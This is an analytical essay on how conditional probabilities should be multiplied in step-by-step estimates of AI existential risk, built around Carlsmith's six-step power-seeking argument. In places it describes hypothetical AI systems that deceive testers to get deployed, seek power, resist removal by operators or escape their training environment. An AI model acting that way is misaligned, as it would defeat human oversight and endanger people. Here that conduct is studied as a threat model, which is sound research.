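# Conditional and unconditional probabilities in step-by-step estimates of AI risk

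## The six-step argument and the rule for multiplying its probabilities

Some forecasters estimate the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI) by splitting the path to catastrophe into steps, giving each step a probability, and multiplying the probabilities. This lets two people who disagree about the final figure see which steps they disagree about. Every probability after the first must assume that all the earlier steps have happened. If the forecaster instead judges each step as it looks today, with the earlier steps still uncertain, the product will usually be wrong.

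*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) gives the most prominent argument of this kind. Carlsmith, a philosopher, wrote it while working for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to examine the beliefs behind its spending on AI. He asked whether humanity might, by 2070, permanently lose power to AI systems it had built and could no longer control, and whether that would be an existential catastrophe, meaning an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures realistically open to human civilisation. He chose 2070 so that many of his readers could expect to still be alive then.

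### The six steps

An APS system is an AI system with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Advanced capability means that it outperforms the best humans at some set of tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion. Agentic planning means that it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world. Strategic awareness means that this model is good enough to represent the effects of gaining or losing power over people. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players of the board game Go, plans in this sense, but it models only the game, so it has no strategic awareness.

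The other term is PS-misaligned, where "PS" stands for power-seeking. Carlsmith counts behaviour as misaligned when its designers did not intend it and it results from the system's objectives. A trading program that loses money because it misjudged a share price is incompetent, but not misaligned. A program running an electrical grid might have a flaw in its objectives that makes it send electricity to one town and cut off another in certain storms. That program is misaligned, and possibly very harmful, but it isn't trying to gain power over anyone. If it broke into other computers to get more processing capacity, or resisted its operators' attempts to remove it, it would be PS-misaligned. The argument concerns how a system would behave in the situations it will actually meet once in use, because a system that would seek power only in a situation that never arises does no harm.

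In plain words, the six steps are these:

1. **Timelines.** By 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems.
2. **Incentives.** There are strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. **Alignment difficulty.** It is much harder to build APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but which still look attractive enough to deploy.
4. **High-impact failures.** Some deployed APS systems do seek power in unintended ways, and together they cause more than $1 trillion of damage (in 2021 dollars).
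5. **Disempowerment.** This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers more or less all of humanity.
6. **Catastrophe.** The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith ends each step after the first with a vertical bar and the numbers of the earlier steps, such as "| (1)–(3)" at step 4. The bar is standard probability notation for "given that". So the probability at step 4 is that of trillion-dollar failures, given that APS systems are feasible, that the incentives to build them are strong, and that safe ones are much harder to make than dangerous ones that look fine.

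The conditions are easy to lose when the argument is retold. Carlsmith later cut the report to less than half its length for *Essays on Longtermism*, a collection from Oxford University Press. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the book's editors, criticises the six steps from that short version in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He gives each step a label and drops the conditions, noting in a footnote that he treats the steps as unconditional claims. This doesn't affect his argument, because he disputes the reasoning behind steps 3 and 4 and doesn't multiply any probabilities. But anyone who estimated a probability for each of his six steps and multiplied them would be answering different questions from the ones in the original.

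### Unconditional, conditional and joint probability

To see the difference, suppose a commuter's diary covers 100 mornings. It rained on 30 of them, and the train was late on 15 of those. The train was also late on 7 of the 70 dry mornings.

The unconditional (or marginal) probability of a late train is the share of all mornings on which the train was late, which is 22 out of 100, or 22%. The conditional probability of a late train given rain, written P(late | rain), is the share of rainy mornings on which the train was late, which is 15 out of 30, or 50%. The joint probability of rain and a late train is the share of all mornings that had both, which is 15 out of 100, or 15%.

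The probability that it rains and the train is late is easily confused with the probability that the train is late given that it rains, because both fractions have the same numerator, 15 mornings. The first is out of all 100 mornings, and the second is out of only the 30 rainy ones. Somebody who has just woken up with the curtains closed should put 15% on "it's raining and my train will be late". Once they open the curtains and see rain, they should put 50% on the train being late.

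### The chain rule

The joint probability follows from the other numbers. Of the 100 mornings, 30 were rainy, and of those 30, the train was late on 15:

15/100 = 30/100 × 15/30

or 15% = 30% × 50%. The 30s cancel, which is all there is to it. The general version is just as short. By definition, the conditional probability of B given A is the joint probability divided by the probability of A:

P(B | A) = P(A and B) / P(A)

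This makes sense as long as A has some chance of happening. Multiply both sides by P(A) and the result is the chain rule for two steps:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

For a third step C, treat "A and B" as a single event and apply the rule again. The probability of all three is P(A and B) × P(C | A and B), and the first factor is already known, so

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

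Three more rounds of the same move give the formula for six steps. With S1 for step 1 and so on, the probability that all six hold is

P(S1) × P(S2 | S1) × P(S3 | S1, S2) × P(S4 | S1 to S3) × P(S5 | S1 to S4) × P(S6 | S1 to S5)

This derivation does not require the steps to be independent. Two events are independent when learning that one has happened makes no difference to the probability of the other, so that P(B | A) equals P(B). Rain and late trains are not independent in the diary, and the rule still gives exactly 15%. Independence matters only if someone wants to replace the 50% with the unconditional 22%, which gives the right answer only when rain has no effect on trains. The probabilities in an AI risk argument can therefore be multiplied even if the steps depend on one another, provided the person giving the numbers has already allowed for that dependence in each of them.

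The rule also works in any order. Starting from the late trains gives 22/100 × 15/22, which is again 15%. But the individual factors change with the order, so a step's probability is hard to interpret without knowing which steps come before it.

### The original figures

Carlsmith gave the first step 65% and the other five 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. The right-hand column of the table applies the chain rule one step at a time.

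| Step | Probability, given all earlier steps | Probability that all steps so far hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The product is 5.1%, which he rounds to 5%. He introduces the calculation with the words "Multiplying these conditional probabilities together", so he clearly meant the numbers to be conditional.

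His reasons fit that reading, most clearly at step 4. He says that the chance of high-impact failures "goes up a lot" given steps 2 and 3, because developers in that world are probably building systems that would seek power and that some people will be tempted to deploy anyway. The remaining 35% reflects his expectation of warning signs beforehand, possible limits on what the systems can do, and the strong reasons everyone has to avoid a trillion-dollar mistake. At step 5 he points out that a trillion dollars of damage, roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is far short of the disempowerment of everybody. He still goes as high as 40%, because a world where things have gone that far is already in serious trouble.

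An appendix to the report shows how much a number can depend on its conditions. There Carlsmith squeezes the argument into three steps, leaving out the one about incentives, and the figure for alignment difficulty falls from 40% to 35%. He explains that he is no longer assuming strong incentives, and that without them a dangerous system is less likely to look attractive enough to deploy. One can work out what he must think about that case. If strong incentives have an 80% chance, then 35% has to be the weighted average of the two possibilities:

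35% = 80% × 40% + 20% × x

which makes x 15%. So nearly the same sentence about alignment gets 40%, 35% or 15%, depending on whether the reader assumes strong incentives, leaves the matter open, or assumes there are none. The three-step version multiplies out to 4.55%, close to the original.

He recognized that this kind of conditioning is hard. He lists several possible biases of many-step arguments, including that it may be "difficult to adequately imagine *updating* on the truth of previous premises", in which case people will treat the steps as less connected than they are. He also mentions the charge that splitting an argument into steps lowers the estimate. He did not think his figures were very stable. When he used low and high guesses for all the steps, the product ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and what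 he had been thinking about.

### The later figures

In a note added to the report in May 2022, Carlsmith said his overall estimate had risen above 10%. He gave no new probabilities for the steps, so readers can't tell from the note which ones had changed.

A year later, in a May 2023 essay, Carlsmith explained what had bothered him by working the chain rule backwards. If the probability of all six steps is 5.1% and the probability of the first is 65%, then the probability of the other five, given the first, is 5.1 divided by 65, or about 8%. His report therefore implied that he should be about 92% confident that things would turn out all right once such systems existed. But when he imagined actually facing machines that outdo people in science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be much more frightened than that.

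This calculation has a small error. Step 1 covers only whether people could build APS systems, while the essay describes a world where somebody has developed them, which is closer to a world where steps 1 and 2 both hold. Dividing by 52% instead gives just under 10%. If his fear was justified, the original figure is still hard to defend, and the problem lies somewhere in the last four probabilities, which the forecaster has to estimate by imagining the strangest worlds.

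Carlsmith's newest figure is less precise. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, his November 2025 announcement that he was moving to the AI company Anthropic, he wrote that he saw a "significant (read: double-digit) probability" that the technology such companies are building will wipe out humanity's whole future. He gave no date and did not tie this estimate to the six steps, so it can't be treated as an update to the 5%.

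### What the product measures

Even if all six numbers are right, 5.1% is only the probability that all six steps hold by 2070. The total risk of an AI catastrophe is that figure plus the probability of a catastrophe in which at least one step fails. The second term can't be negative, which is why Carlsmith calls estimates of this kind lower bounds.

He had in mind cases where developers build PS-misaligned systems out of scientific curiosity, without a strong incentive, or accidentally deploy one that nobody found attractive. A system too limited to count as an APS system might also seek power. For power-seeking catastrophes like these, he would add "maybe" a percentage point or two, which takes the total to 6% or 7%. He admitted that the adjustment was unprincipled. But he also said he would feel much less worried if he learned that one of the six steps was false, at least for the following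 half-century, so he clearly thought the steps covered most of the danger he had in view.

His calculation leaves out cases where AI puts power into the hands of the wrong people, cases where misaligned systems cause a catastrophe without seeking power, and anything that happens after 2070. He notes that a later date would raise the numbers.

For the same reason, the other 94.9% is not the probability that all goes well. By the table, 35 of those percentage points belong to worlds where APS systems are still not feasible in 2070, and another 31 to worlds where the first two steps hold but alignment turns out not to be so hard. The six numbers don't measure how dangerous AI is in either case. Estimating the probability of any kind of AI catastrophe requires estimating the risk in such worlds separately and adding it. If one of the six numbers were raised to include that risk, it would no longer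 be an estimate of the conditional probability for its step.

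## What an unconditional number does to the final figure

Suppose a forecaster has sound views about every step, but at one of them, step k, answers the question as it looks today and forgets to assume the earlier steps. The chain rule needs P(Sk | S1 to Sk−1) in that place, and the forecaster has supplied P(Sk). Every other factor is correct, so dividing the faulty product by the true joint probability cancels all of them and leaves

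faulty product / true joint probability = P(Sk) / P(Sk | S1 to Sk−1)

If this ratio, the error factor, is 0.5, the final figure is half what it should be. The mistake can't happen at step 1 because nothing comes before it. At any later step k, it doesn't affect the final figure only if the two probabilities are equal, which means that learning all the earlier steps had happened would not change the forecaster's probability for step k.

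### How large the error can be

An unconditional probability is a weighted average over the futures in which the earlier steps hold and the futures in which they don't. With E for "all the earlier steps hold",

P(Sk) = P(E) × P(Sk | E) + P(not E) × P(Sk | not E)

Dividing both sides by P(Sk | E) gives

error factor = P(E) + P(not E) × P(Sk | not E) / P(Sk | E)

The fraction at the end determines the direction of the error. If step k is less likely when the earlier steps fail, the fraction and the error factor are both below 1, and the final figure is too low. If step k is more likely when they fail, the final figure is too high.

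The error factor has both a lower and an upper limit. It can't fall below P(E), because the last term can't be negative. If the earlier steps have a 20% chance of all holding, one slip can reduce the final figure to no less than a fifth of its correct value. The error factor also can't exceed 1 / P(Sk | E), because P(Sk) can't exceed 100%. At a step whose conditional probability is 95%, a slip can inflate the final figure by about 5% at most, though it can still shrink it a great deal.

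### A product that is too low

Suppose an estimate has two steps, hard alignment and then a serious failure. The probability that alignment is hard is 40%. The probability of a serious failure is 65% if alignment is hard and 5% if it isn't. Out of 100 possible futures, 40 have hard alignment and 26 of those contain a failure, so the probability of hard alignment followed by failure is 26%. The other 60 futures contain 3 more failures.

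A forecaster who forgets the condition counts failures across all 100 futures and answers 29%, which is the unconditional probability of failure. Multiplying it by 40% gives 11.6%, less than half the correct figure. The formula gives the same ratio, 29 / 65, or about 0.45.

The forecaster has, in effect, double-counted the chance that alignment is easy. That chance lowered the first number to 40% and then lowered the second from 65% to 29%, because little goes wrong in most of the futures the forecaster considered.

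Multiplying unconditional probabilities has caused trouble outside AI. In 1999 an English court convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons, a conviction the Court of Appeal later quashed. An expert witness had told the jury that the chance of two cot deaths (sudden, unexplained deaths of infants) in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million, which he calculated by squaring the chance of one, about 1 in 8,500. In the Royal Statistical Society's *Letter from the President to the Lord Chancellor* (2002), Peter Green pointed out that squaring is valid only if the deaths are independent. Unknown genetic or environmental causes may run in a family and make a second death much more likely after a first. He wrote that the error was probably very large and almost certainly went against the defendant.

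Joyce (2002), in *Beyond reasonable doubt*, a magazine article on the case, put the chance that an average baby will die a cot death at 1 in 1,303. Drawing on an analysis by the mathematician Ray Hill, she put the chance for a baby whose sibling had already died that way at roughly 1 in 100. Squaring 1 in 1,303 gives about 1 in 1.7 million, while the chain rule gives about 1 in 130,000. Using the unconditional number for the second death therefore makes double cot deaths look 13 times rarer than they are. The witness's figure of 1 in 73 million was lower still because the witness started from the lower rate for affluent, non-smoking families.

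Researchers can measure the effect directly in AI systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment in which one AI agent handed work to another on 18,000 tasks. When both agents were copies of the same language model, they failed together on 90% of the tasks on which either failed. At the paper's failure rate of about 39% for agents that share a model, both would fail on roughly 37% of tasks, compared with the 15% found by multiplying 39% by 39% as if their failures were independent.

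Bhardwaj and colleagues also state the error as a difference. For two events, the true joint probability minus the product of their unconditional probabilities is their covariance, a standard measure of how much they tend to occur together. In the alignment example, the covariance is 0.144, the difference between 26% and 11.6%.

### A product that is too high

Covariance can also be negative. Suppose a system has a 40% chance of being misaligned. Developers deploy 70% of systems overall but only 50% of misaligned ones, because their tests catch some of the misaligned systems. This means they deploy about 83% of aligned systems. The probability that a system is both misaligned and deployed is 40% × 50%, or 20%. Using the overall deployment rate instead gives 40% × 70%, or 28%, which is too high by a factor of 1.4.

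A pair of steps like this is plausible. Carlsmith expects ordinary testing to reveal many alignment problems before deployment, unless the system deceives its testers. He also expects regulation, liability and fear of a backlash to discourage decision-makers from deploying systems they are unsure about. All of these would make deployment less likely given misalignment than it is in general.

Using an unconditional probability where a conditional one is needed can make the final figure too low or too high. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lists this mistake first among the errors by which people make an event look improbable. It does make the figure too low when each step makes the next more likely, but it makes the figure too high when an earlier step makes a later one less likely.

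### More than one slip

If a forecaster uses unconditional numbers at several steps, the error factors multiply. Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel. For example, factors of 0.45 and 1.4 multiply to 0.63. A forecaster could even reach the right final figure from wrong numbers by luck, but changing one of those numbers would make the figure wrong.

When the errors from using unconditional probabilities all go in the same direction, the total error grows very fast. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten safeguards that each fail with probability 10%, where a disaster requires all ten to fail. If the failures are independent, the probability of disaster is 1 in 10 billion. If they are perfectly correlated, so that the safeguards all fail together or not at all, it is 1 in 10. The first factor in the chain rule is 10% in both cases,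 but with perfect correlation the other nine should be 100%. Using 10% for those nine, which is the correct unconditional probability for each safeguard, makes each factor ten times too small and the final figure a billion times too small.

Real safeguards lie somewhere between these extremes. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and seven general ways they might fail, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many weaknesses but also differ a fair amount. Their analysis is theoretical, so it gives a reason to distrust the 1 in 10 billion but doesn't provide a better number.

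### Nested steps

Steps are nested if each can be true only when all the earlier ones are. In a knockout tournament, for example, a team can reach the final only if it has reached the semi-final. For nested steps, P(Sk | not E) is zero, and the error factor takes its lowest possible value, P(E). Using an unconditional probability at step k therefore multiplies the answer by the joint probability of all the earlier steps.

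The next table does this with Carlsmith's six numbers, treating his steps as fully nested for the moment. The unconditional probability of each step then equals the joint probability of all the steps up to and including it. The last column shows the final figure if the forecaster mistakenly uses the unconditional probability at that step alone.

| Step | Conditional number | Unconditional number, if nested | Final figure after one slip here |
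|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Timelines | 65% | 65% | 5.1% (no slip possible) |
| 2. Incentives | 80% | 52% | 3.3% |
| 3. Alignment difficulty | 40% | 20.8% | 2.7% |
| 4. High-impact failures | 65% | 13.5% | 1.1% |
| 5. Disempowerment | 40% | 5.4% | 0.7% |
| 6. Catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 0.3% |

Using an unconditional probability in place of a conditional one lowers the final estimate more at a later step, because it counts the uncertainty of more earlier steps twice. Making this mistake only at step 4 lowers the estimated risk from about 1 in 20 to about 1 in 90.

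A forecaster who gives the unconditional number at every step ends up with 0.0026%, or about 1 in 38,000, which is nearly 2,000 times too small. The 65% for timelines is part of all six unconditional numbers, so the forecaster's doubt that APS systems will arrive by 2070 enters the product six times. The 80% for incentives enters five times, the 40% for alignment difficulty four times, and so on down to the 95%, which enters once.

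None of these unconditional numbers is unreasonable. A person who accepts all of Carlsmith's conditional figures should think that AI has about a 5.4% chance of permanently disempowering humanity by 2070 by the route he describes. They should give that same figure if asked about step 5 with no assumptions. But it is a mistake to then multiply it by the probabilities of the earlier steps, because it already takes them into account.

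### Which of Carlsmith's steps are nested

His actual steps are only partly nested. Their wording settles most of the cases.

Step 4 is about deployed APS systems, and people can deploy them only if it is possible to build them, so step 4 is nested in step 1. Step 5 is about whether "this power-seeking" grows, meaning the power-seeking in step 4, so it can't be true unless step 4 is. Step 6 refers in the same way to the disempowerment in step 5. Steps 1, 4, 5 and 6 therefore form a strictly nested chain.

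Steps 2 and 3 are not part of that chain. Trillion-dollar failures do not logically require strong incentives, since somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity. Nor do they require alignment to be much harder than misalignment, since a careless developer could get it wrong even if it were only slightly harder.

Step 3 isn't nested in step 2 either. It compares the difficulty of two engineering tasks, and one can be harder than the other whether or not anyone has a strong reason to attempt them. Carlsmith's numbers imply a 15% chance of step 3 without strong incentives (see the previous section), whereas strict nesting would make that chance zero. One can even ask whether alignment would be the harder task in a world where neither kind of APS system is feasible by 2070.

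Step 2 comes close to being nested in step 1, because Carlsmith uses "incentives" in a sense that depends on what people can make. If people want tables and can only make flammable ones, he says, then there are incentives to make flammable tables. On that usage, it is hard to see how there could be incentives to build APS systems that nobody can build. In the ordinary sense of the word, step 2 could hold without step 1, since people have strong incentives to make many things they can't, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease.

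These gaps make the unconditional numbers somewhat higher than in the table, so a slip lowers the final figure somewhat less. For example, Carlsmith's figures imply a 44% chance that APS systems are feasible but step 2 or step 3 fails. If high-impact failures had a 5% chance in those futures, the unconditional probability of step 4 would be 15.7% instead of 13.5%, and a slip there would produce a final figure of 1.2% instead of 1.1%. If they had a 20% chance, the final figure would be 1.8%. The nested figures give the largest possible error, but they are a decent guide to its actual size unless failures are common without steps 2 and 3.

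The table has its largest loss at step 6, but in practice people are very unlikely to give an unconditional number there. That number would literally be the chance that disempowerment happens and is a catastrophe, and almost nobody would read the question that way. People asked "Would this be a catastrophe?" are likely to assume that "this" has happened, and so condition on step 5 without trying. The wording of step 4 doesn't prompt them to condition on earlier steps, because the sentence makes sense on its own.

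### Conditioning on only some of the earlier steps

A forecaster may also condition on only some of the earlier steps, for example by assuming that APS systems are feasible but forgetting to assume that alignment is hard. The denominator of the error factor is still the probability of the step given all the earlier steps, but the numerator is now its probability given only the assumptions the forecaster made.

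The table below applies this to step 4, again treating the steps as nested.

| Earlier steps assumed | Number given at step 4 | Final figure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.5% | 1.1% |
| Step 1 | 20.8% | 1.6% |
| Steps 1 and 2 | 26% | 2.1% |
| Steps 1, 2 and 3 | 65% | 5.1% |

Most of the loss comes from forgetting step 3. When steps are nested, forgetting one multiplies the answer by that step's own conditional probability, so an unlikely step costs more to forget than a likely one. Strong incentives had an 80% chance anyway, and assuming them changes little. The assumption that alignment is hard is worth a factor of 2.5, and it's also the one that a forecaster who finds it implausible will be least inclined to take on board. (If failures have a 5% chance when alignment is easy, as in the earlier example, the 26% becomes 29% and the final figure 2.3%.)

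Conditioning an estimate on only some of the earlier steps can have little effect on the final figure. Carlsmith's 35% for alignment difficulty, from the version of his argument without an incentives step, is conditional on step 1 but not step 2. Using it instead of his 40% in the six-step product would lower the result from 5.1% to 4.5%, which is well within the range he said his estimate varied across with his mood.

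Remembering one more condition can make an estimate less accurate. Suppose the chance that developers deploy a certain system is 70% overall, 85% given strong incentives, and 65% given strong incentives and misalignment. A forecaster who forgets both conditions will use 70%, which is 8% too high. One who remembers only the incentives will use 85%, which is 31% too high, because it includes the condition that raises the chance of deployment but omits the one that lowers it.

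Formal models run into the same difficulty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a review of ways to quantify AI risk, lists dependencies between the steps of a scenario as a hurdle, along with scarce data and general uncertainty. A common compromise is to let each step depend only on the one before it. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) do this in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, which uses experts' estimates in nine models that split AI-assisted cyberattacks into steps. They condition each step on whether the previous one succeeded or failed, and acknowledge that this leaves out other dependencies.

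For three steps the compromise amounts to using

P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | B)

where the chain rule has P(C | A, B) at the end. The two agree only if, for somebody who already knows that B happened, hearing about A would add nothing.

In an invented example, half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at each step of an attack with probability 90%, while the other half are unskilled and succeed with probability 30%. The average success rate at any one step is 60%. After one success, the attacker is more likely to be skilled, so the chance of succeeding at the next step rises to 75%. After two successes it rises to 84%, but a model that conditions each step only on the one before it still uses 75%.

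Over three steps the model is still fairly accurate. The true probability of complete success is 38%, the model's figure is 34%, and multiplying the unconditional 60% three times gives 22%. Over six steps the three figures are 27%, 14% and 5%. Looking back one step is much better than not looking back at all, but a long record of success is strong evidence about the attacker, and the model leaves out most of it by looking back only one step.

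Similarly, in an argument about AI risk, if timelines, incentives and alignment have all gone the worrying way, that may be evidence about broader conditions, such as how well institutions handle new technology. A forecaster who assumes only the previous step when estimating each one leaves this evidence out.

### What unconditional numbers can establish on their own

A reader who has only the unconditional numbers can still put some limits on the joint probability.

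If A has a probability of 60% and B 50%, then out of 100 possible futures, A is true in 60 and B in 50. Both can be true in at most 50 futures, because B is true in only 50. They must both be true in at least 10, because 60 and 50 add up to 110 and there are only 100 futures. The joint probability can therefore be anything from 10% to 50%. Assuming independence gives 30%, which happens to be the midpoint, but the two probabilities give no more reason to choose it than any other value in the range.

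For n steps the general rule is

max(0, sum of the probabilities − (n − 1)) ≤ joint probability ≤ smallest of the probabilities

These limits are called the Fréchet bounds. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that both ends are attainable, so nobody can tighten them without information about how the steps depend on each other. They also point out that the lower bound is often useless. It is zero whenever the average probability is at or below 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of steps. For six steps that threshold is about 83%, so a six-step risk argument will rarely have a lower bound above zero.

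The bounds contain the right answer in both two-step examples. Probabilities of 40% and 29% allow a range of 0% to 29%, and the right answer was 26%. Probabilities of 40% and 70% allow a range of 10% to 40%, and the right answer was 20%.

Engineers use the lower bound in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies it to a made-up argument that a company could detect a new kind of AI-enabled cyberattack and take its system offline within seven days. The claim rests on seven supporting judgements, each with its own probability. Multiplying these probabilities, which assumes the judgements are independent, gives 20% confidence in the claim. The "sum of doubts" method instead adds up the probabilities that each judgement is wrong and subtracts the total from 100%, which gives the lower Fréchet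 bound. Here the doubts add up to more than 100%, so the bound is zero.

The sum is exact when no two of the doubts can be true together. The paper describes it as exact when the doubts are independent, but in that case it overstates the total doubt. Either way, the method gives a cautious lower bound on the conclusion's probability. The two calculations give similar results when every number is near 100%. To reach 95% confidence in the seven-day claim, both require each of the seven judgements to be about 99.3% certain. Carlsmith's steps have much lower probabilities, so the assumption about dependence matters far more in an argument like his.

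Information about pairs and triples of steps narrows the range of possible values for the final figure. Using four-stage data from AI agents, Bhardwaj and colleagues first took how often each stage succeeded and how often each pair succeeded together. These rates showed that the success rate for the whole chain must be at least 25%. Adding how often each group of three succeeded together raised that minimum to 41% and shrank the range by 86%. They could count these successes because they could run the agents thousands of times. The years to 2070 will happen only once, so for an argument like Carlsmith's the same information has to come from somebody's judgement about what one step implies for another.

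Nested steps are the exception, because their logic supplies that information. The unconditional numbers in the nested version of Carlsmith's argument were 65%, 52%, 20.8%, 13.5%, 5.4% and 5.1%. The Fréchet bounds allow a joint probability anywhere from 0% to 5.1%, but the last step can't be true unless all the others are, so the right value is the upper bound. A reader who is sure that the steps are nested and the numbers are unconditional can take the last number as the answer without multiplying.

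## What the earlier steps imply for power-seeking, deployment and disempowerment

To estimate each conditional probability in the chain rule, the scorer has to picture a world in which the earlier steps have come true and work out what else is probably true there. This is hard for steps 3 to 6 of Carlsmith's argument, because the same assumption often gives reasons both to raise and to lower the next probability.

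### Step 3: alignment difficulty

At step 3 the scorer must assume that, some time before 2070, people can afford to build APS systems and have strong reasons to do so, which means AI research has gone very well. Carlsmith thinks researchers who had got that far would not necessarily have learned to make the systems safe, because safety is usually an extra requirement. It is easier to write an email program than a secure email program, and easier to start a nuclear chain reaction than to build a safe reactor. He also expects APS systems to be harder to make safe than most technology. Engineers may not understand how a system produced by machine learning reaches its decisions. A system that would benefit from passing a safety test may behave well only during the test. And a mistake could spread like a virus that has escaped from a laboratory.

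Aschenbrenner (2021), who reviewed the report at Open Philanthropy's invitation, drew more comfort from the same assumption. In *Alignment report reviewer questions*, he expects APS systems to arrive well after other very capable AI, and argues that by then people will have years of experience and powerful tools to help with alignment. Carlsmith replied that such tools would help a great deal if people could trust their answers, but that getting trustworthy answers from a very capable AI is itself an alignment problem.

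The assumption in step 1 that APS systems become feasible doesn't clearly raise or lower the probability for step 3, because it covers both early and late arrival. If the systems become feasible soon, methods like today's will probably have been enough to build them and safety researchers will have had little time, whereas researchers will have had decades if it happens in the 2060s. Carlsmith took a similar view in his replies to Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which are included in Soares's *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021). Carlsmith wrote that how easy alignment is and when the systems arrive seem largely unrelated.

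Step 2 matters more, since conditioning on strong incentives raises Carlsmith's figure from an implied 15% to 40%. The increase comes from one phrase in step 3.

### What "superficially attractive to deploy" means

Step 3 compares safe APS systems only with dangerous ones that are "at least superficially attractive to deploy". Without this phrase, the step would be almost trivially true, because a dangerous system that does nothing useful is easy to build. Such a system would also do no harm, because nobody would use it. For example, people wouldn't buy a cleaning robot if engineers couldn't stop it from killing the cat.

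A dangerous system can attract users by deceiving them about its safety, but Carlsmith regards such deception as a fairly specific behaviour. The system's goals must reach far enough into the future for deployment to matter to them, deployment must advance those goals enough, and nobody must detect the deception. A system can also attract users without looking safe. It may be so useful that they overestimate their ability to control it, or they may know the danger and deploy it anyway because they get the profit while everyone shares the risk.

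Carlsmith illustrates this with genetically engineered chimpanzees that are cleverer than people. They will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment, but would seize power if that got them more of either. Even if everybody knew this, somebody would still put them to work in a bad enough pandemic. Another reviewer, in a second completed copy of Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*, wrote that the discussion of why people might use systems they know to be misaligned had changed their views more than any other part of the report. A scorer who takes "attractive" to mean "apparently aligned" leaves these cases out, so their estimate will probably be too low.

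Strong incentives make a dangerous system more tempting to deploy, which raises the probability of step 3, but they also give companies a reason to pay for alignment, which lowers it. Aschenbrenner expects developers to solve the basic alignment problems, because an AI that doesn't do roughly what its users want is useless. He accepts Carlsmith's 40%, but thinks nearly all of it comes from cases where systems are only subtly misaligned. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a response to Yudkowsky, instead predicts that companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late.

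The disagreement is about whether the alignment customers pay for also prevents power-seeking in situations no customer has yet met. Customers can complain about a system that ignores instructions, but not about one that follows every instruction until it has a good opportunity to stop. Incentives therefore do more to make systems useful than to make them safe in the sense step 3 requires, and assuming step 2 should raise the probability of step 3, as it does for Carlsmith.

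### Step 4: high-impact failures

At step 4, the scorer must assume that safe APS systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones that people want to use. This assumption raises Carlsmith's number "a lot". How far it should rise depends partly on how many companies and governments can build APS systems. If 20 of them each have a 5% chance of deploying a dangerous system, and they decide independently, the probability that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. If they all rely on the same tests and rules, so that they succeed or fail together, the probability is 5%. Carlsmith expects caution to vary considerably between developers, which favours the higher figure. He also says that the ease of alignment affects all developers at once, and assuming step 3 already means that alignment is hard for all of them. Step 4 depends on whether every developer will hold back, but a scorer can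 easily make the mistake of considering only one imagined developer.

There are also good reasons to expect developers to hold back. Carlsmith points out that if engineers couldn't stop planes from crashing, people wouldn't fly, so we wouldn't see them dying in crashes all the time. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX cost the company around $20 billion directly, and tens of billions more in cancelled orders. Aschenbrenner thinks that society is, if anything, far too cautious about new technology. During the Covid-19 pandemic, he notes, regulators stopped the use of a vaccine over extremely rare side effects, and no country in 2020 ran trials that deliberately infected volunteers, although these could have brought vaccines forward by months. Carlsmith granted that this was helpful to keep in mind, but gave gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, as an example of too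 little caution.

Soares expects much less caution. He imagines developers who find their system making plans to kill everyone, retrain it until the plans stop appearing, and carry on. He also imagines a team that deploys an unsafe system because a foreign government has a copy and is already using it recklessly. Carlsmith thinks the head of a lab who saw such plans would do more than retrain the system, but he finds the foreign government scenario "pretty imaginable".

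How much this should lower the probability of step 4 depends on when the trouble becomes visible. If it is obvious before deployment and deters everyone, the dangerous systems aren't attractive to deploy, and step 3 is already false. Carlsmith cites the effectiveness of ordinary testing as a reason to doubt step 3. Someone who lowers the probability of step 3 because tests will expose dangerous systems, and then lowers step 4 by the full amount for the same reason, has counted the tests twice. The estimate for step 4 should reflect trouble that appears later, when systems are in use and have done some damage, but less than a trillion dollars' worth. Carlsmith expects a good number of such warnings, so for him step 4 can be true only if people fail to respond to them adequately.

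Visible trouble might also delay deployment rather than prevent it. Carlsmith told Soares that he expects significant delays between developing an AI system and using it at scale, at least for many purposes. He doesn't think, for example, that an army would let the first advanced system it acquired control its nuclear weapons. A five-year delay would make step 4 false if APS systems arrived in 2067, because the deadline is 2070. If they arrived in 2040, the delay would help only if people used the time to make the systems safer or decided not to deploy them at all. The scorer therefore has to estimate when step 1 comes true, as well as assume that it does.

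### Systems that nobody finds attractive

A dangerous system might also escape without anybody wanting to use it. Carlsmith uses the term "unintentional deployment" for a system that breaks out of its training environment and gains influence in the world. When he asked Soares which catastrophes the steps might miss, this was the main one Soares picked. Soares also argued that how attractive a system looks may hardly matter to developers who feel they have no choice but to deploy it.

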